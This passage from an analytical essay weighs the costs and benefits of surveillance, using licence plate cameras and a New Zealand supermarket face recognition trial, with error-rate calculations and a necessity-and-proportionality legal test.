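Suppose a town has 300 car thefts a year and rents 40 cameras. The Washington Post gives a typical price of about $3,000 per camera per year. The calculation below uses the British unit cost of a vehicle theft and the earlier middle estimate for a stalking victim.

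- An 11% reduction prevents 33 thefts, worth about £644,000.
- The cameras cost about £90,000, leaving a benefit of £554,000.
- At £11,100 per victim, officers would have to stalk about 50 people a year to cancel that benefit.

Fifty is a lot of victims for one town, even if most misuse goes undetected. But if the cameras reduced theft by only 2%, they would prevent six thefts worth £117,000, and three victims would be enough. So the result depends heavily on whether the 11% is right. Lum, Koper and colleagues found in *Measuring the Cost-Effectiveness of New Technologies in Policing* that the effect of such technology depends heavily on how a police force uses it, so the result may also vary between towns.

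The calculation leaves out innocent drivers whom the police stop by mistake. The Institute for Justice (2026) found 27 cases since 2018 in which plate-reader errors led to wrongful stops, and officers pointed guns in nearly two-thirds of them. The count is a minimum because it comes from press reports and court records.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has defended the system by comparing its misuse with the more than one million investigations that Flock says it supports each year. As with trackers, the marginal effect matters more than the totals, so a town should ask how many investigations each restriction on searches would prevent. Flock gives agencies the option of requiring a criminal case number for every search. Making this compulsory would probably obstruct few genuine investigations.

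A stricter proposal, described by Reason Foundation, would require police to get a warrant to look up where a car had been more than 24 hours earlier. It exempts stolen vehicles and emergencies, so it should preserve most of the benefit against car theft. An officer could still misuse the previous day's records, but would need a judge's approval to look through months of a former wife's journeys. Christian Quinn, a former police commander, warns that warrants could delay urgent searches, so the wording of the emergency exemption is important.

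### A supermarket trial in New Zealand

Some shops use face recognition to identify people who have caused trouble before. Software compares each visitor's face with a watchlist and alerts staff to a possible match. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, tried this in 25 shops between February and September 2024. New Zealand's privacy commissioner had recommended the trial and ran an inquiry alongside it.

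According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), the cameras scanned faces 225,972,004 times, including repeat scans of the same person. The system deleted 99.999% of the images within a minute. It produced 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

The shops were supposed to list only people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, particularly violently. They could not list children or share their watchlists, and two trained staff had to check each alert. The commissioner concluded that the intrusion was high, because the system collected images of every visitor's face, but that these safeguards reduced it to an acceptable level. The trial therefore complied with the Privacy Act.

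Scarlatti, an analytics firm that evaluated the trial, estimated that face recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by about 16%, preventing around 100 incidents (RNZ, 2024). Its director attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching people the system had flagged.

If 100 incidents are 16% of the total, the 25 shops would otherwise have had about 625. Yet according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, the company had reported only 130 incidents of assault or abuse across all 320 of its shops in an earlier six-month period. Shops in the trial may have recorded incidents more thoroughly, or included milder ones, since Scarlatti also counted disorderly conduct. If many of the 100 were mild, the benefit is smaller than "serious harm" suggests.

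The comparison was also weaker than planned. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* cites the full inquiry report as saying that shops without face recognition became less willing to supply data as the trial went on. The evaluators had to rely on a non-random comparison of changes over time. The 16% is a reasonable first estimate, but a randomised trial with complete records could produce a very different figure.

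### Counting false accusations

Foodstuffs first reported one misidentification and said staff had "established" the identity of four other customers by speaking to them. Consumer NZ counted all five as errors. The inquiry later found up to 13 cases in which staff approached the wrong person or skipped the two-person check. The error rate depends on which total those cases are divided by.

| Compared with | Number | Rate for 13 possible errors |
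|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 225,972,004 | 1 in 17 million |
| Alerts | 1,742 | 1 in 134 |
| People approached | About 870 | 1 in 67 |

The first rate measures the risk per scan, and the last measures how often staff were wrong when they confronted someone. The last is more useful for judging the checks, because most shoppers never reach the point where staff could accuse them. Sagen adds 104 cases with unclear notes to reach 117 possible failures. This total is an upper limit, since staff may have correctly identified many of the people in the unclear cases or never approached them.

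One of the people misidentified was a Māori woman in Rotorua. Staff ordered her to leave even though she showed identification. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025) reports that Foodstuffs raised the system's matching threshold from 90% to 92.5% after errors harmed two people.

Better matching may not be enough, because staff can still approach the wrong person. At a Sainsbury's supermarket in London, the facial recognition system flagged someone else, but staff took Warren Rajah's shopping from him and told him to leave, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). To prove he was not on the watchlist, Rajah sent his passport and a photograph to Facewatch, the system's supplier. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher. In November 2026, Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly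 Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reported a similar confusion at another London branch.

The watchlist itself can also be wrong, so even software that recognises faces perfectly can lead staff to accuse an innocent person. Staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long that he had stolen £75 of goods on an earlier visit, but security footage showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats.

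### Where a matrix fits badly

The surveillance in the supermarket trial causes a slight intrusion millions of times and prevents a small number of serious incidents, which is the reverse of the pattern with trackers.

Suppose each of the 100 prevented incidents was as harmful as an offence of violence without injury, which costs £6,850. The total benefit is then £685,000, or about 0.3 pence per scan. Ignoring the cost of the system and of false accusations, the trial did more good than harm only if a scan did the average shopper less than 0.3 pence of harm. Nobody can measure such a small harm. The military matrix doesn't help, because it would rate the scans "frequent" and "negligible", and therefore Medium, whether each one did a hundredth of a penny of harm or £50.

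Anyone who thinks that enough small thefts can outweigh a killing should also accept that enough small intrusions, such as scans of shoppers, can outweigh an assault. To be consistent, a shopkeeper who adds up the thefts has to add up the scans as well.

Some harms of surveillance have no single event to count. Several women whom officers had tracked changed their habits, and some drove relatives' cars to avoid the cameras. Other people may stay away from a clinic or a protest because of cameras, even if no officer searches for them. An assessor could count the people who change their behaviour, or the journeys they give up. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, a British survey, includes questions about effects on behaviour. But people may not act as they expect, so counting visits to a place before and after cameras are installed would be better evidence.

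Errors may also affect some ethnic groups more than others. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from 3.1 million images, and eight involved Black or ethnic-minority people, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Whether this shows bias depends partly on who walked past the cameras. If 40% of those people were from these groups and errors were equally likely for everyone, eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 1% of the time. If the share was 60%, it would happen about 17% of the time. In New Zealand, Foodstuffs did not record the ethnicity of the people it misidentified, so nobody can make this rough check there. A matrix with one row for "misidentification" would hide any difference between groups in both countries.

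The people under surveillance also may not have agreed to it. Sagen quotes the inquiry's finding that only 67% of surveyed customers knew their shop was using face recognition. Even those who knew may have had nowhere else to buy food. The earlier argument about people who bear a risk without sharing the benefit applies to shoppers too, although they gain something if the shop becomes safer.

### Necessity and proportionality

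Human rights law offers another way to judge surveillance. When a state interferes with someone's privacy, it needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society". Courts commonly ask four questions:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure help to achieve it?
3. Would a less intrusive measure achieve it well enough?
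4. Do the benefits justify the harm to the people affected?

Privacy regulators apply similar tests to businesses. New Zealand's privacy commissioner said that face recognition had to be necessary and proportionate as well as effective.

This approach handles harms that don't arise from a single event better than a matrix does, because recording someone's face or journey already counts as an interference that needs justification. The third question also requires an institution to compare its preferred system with less intrusive options, not only with doing nothing. A system that does more good than harm can still fail if one of those options would work nearly as well.

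Ordinary security cameras are one possible alternative. In *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention*, Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019) reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that cameras reduced crime by about 13% overall. The effect was largest in car parks, and violent crime did not fall significantly. Ordinary cameras might therefore be a reasonable substitute for plate readers in a car park, but they look less promising for preventing assaults in a supermarket.

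More recent evidence doesn't settle the choice. Supporters of plate readers cite studies of ordinary cameras in Medellín, Stockholm and Montevideo as encouraging, but Reason Foundation argues that these studies measure the deterrent effect of a visible camera, not the benefit of a searchable record of everyone's journeys. The 13% from ordinary cameras and the 11% from plate readers aren't directly comparable either, because the camera figure mostly covers crime in the places under watch, while the plate reader figure covers car theft across a police agency's whole area.

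Applying the legal test still requires estimates of frequency and severity. A court can't decide whether face recognition helps without something like the 16% figure, or whether the intrusion is proportionate without knowing how often staff accuse the wrong person. The New Zealand trial also left the third question largely unanswered. Even with complete data, comparing shops with and without face recognition would not have shown what extra security guards could achieve. That would have required a third group of shops, with extra guards instead of face recognition.

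Suppose such a trial found that guards prevented 80 incidents and face recognition prevented 100. Guards would be less intrusive but less effective, so a court would have to decide whether preventing 20 more incidents justified 226 million scans. It would need to know whether those 20 were assaults or shouting matches.
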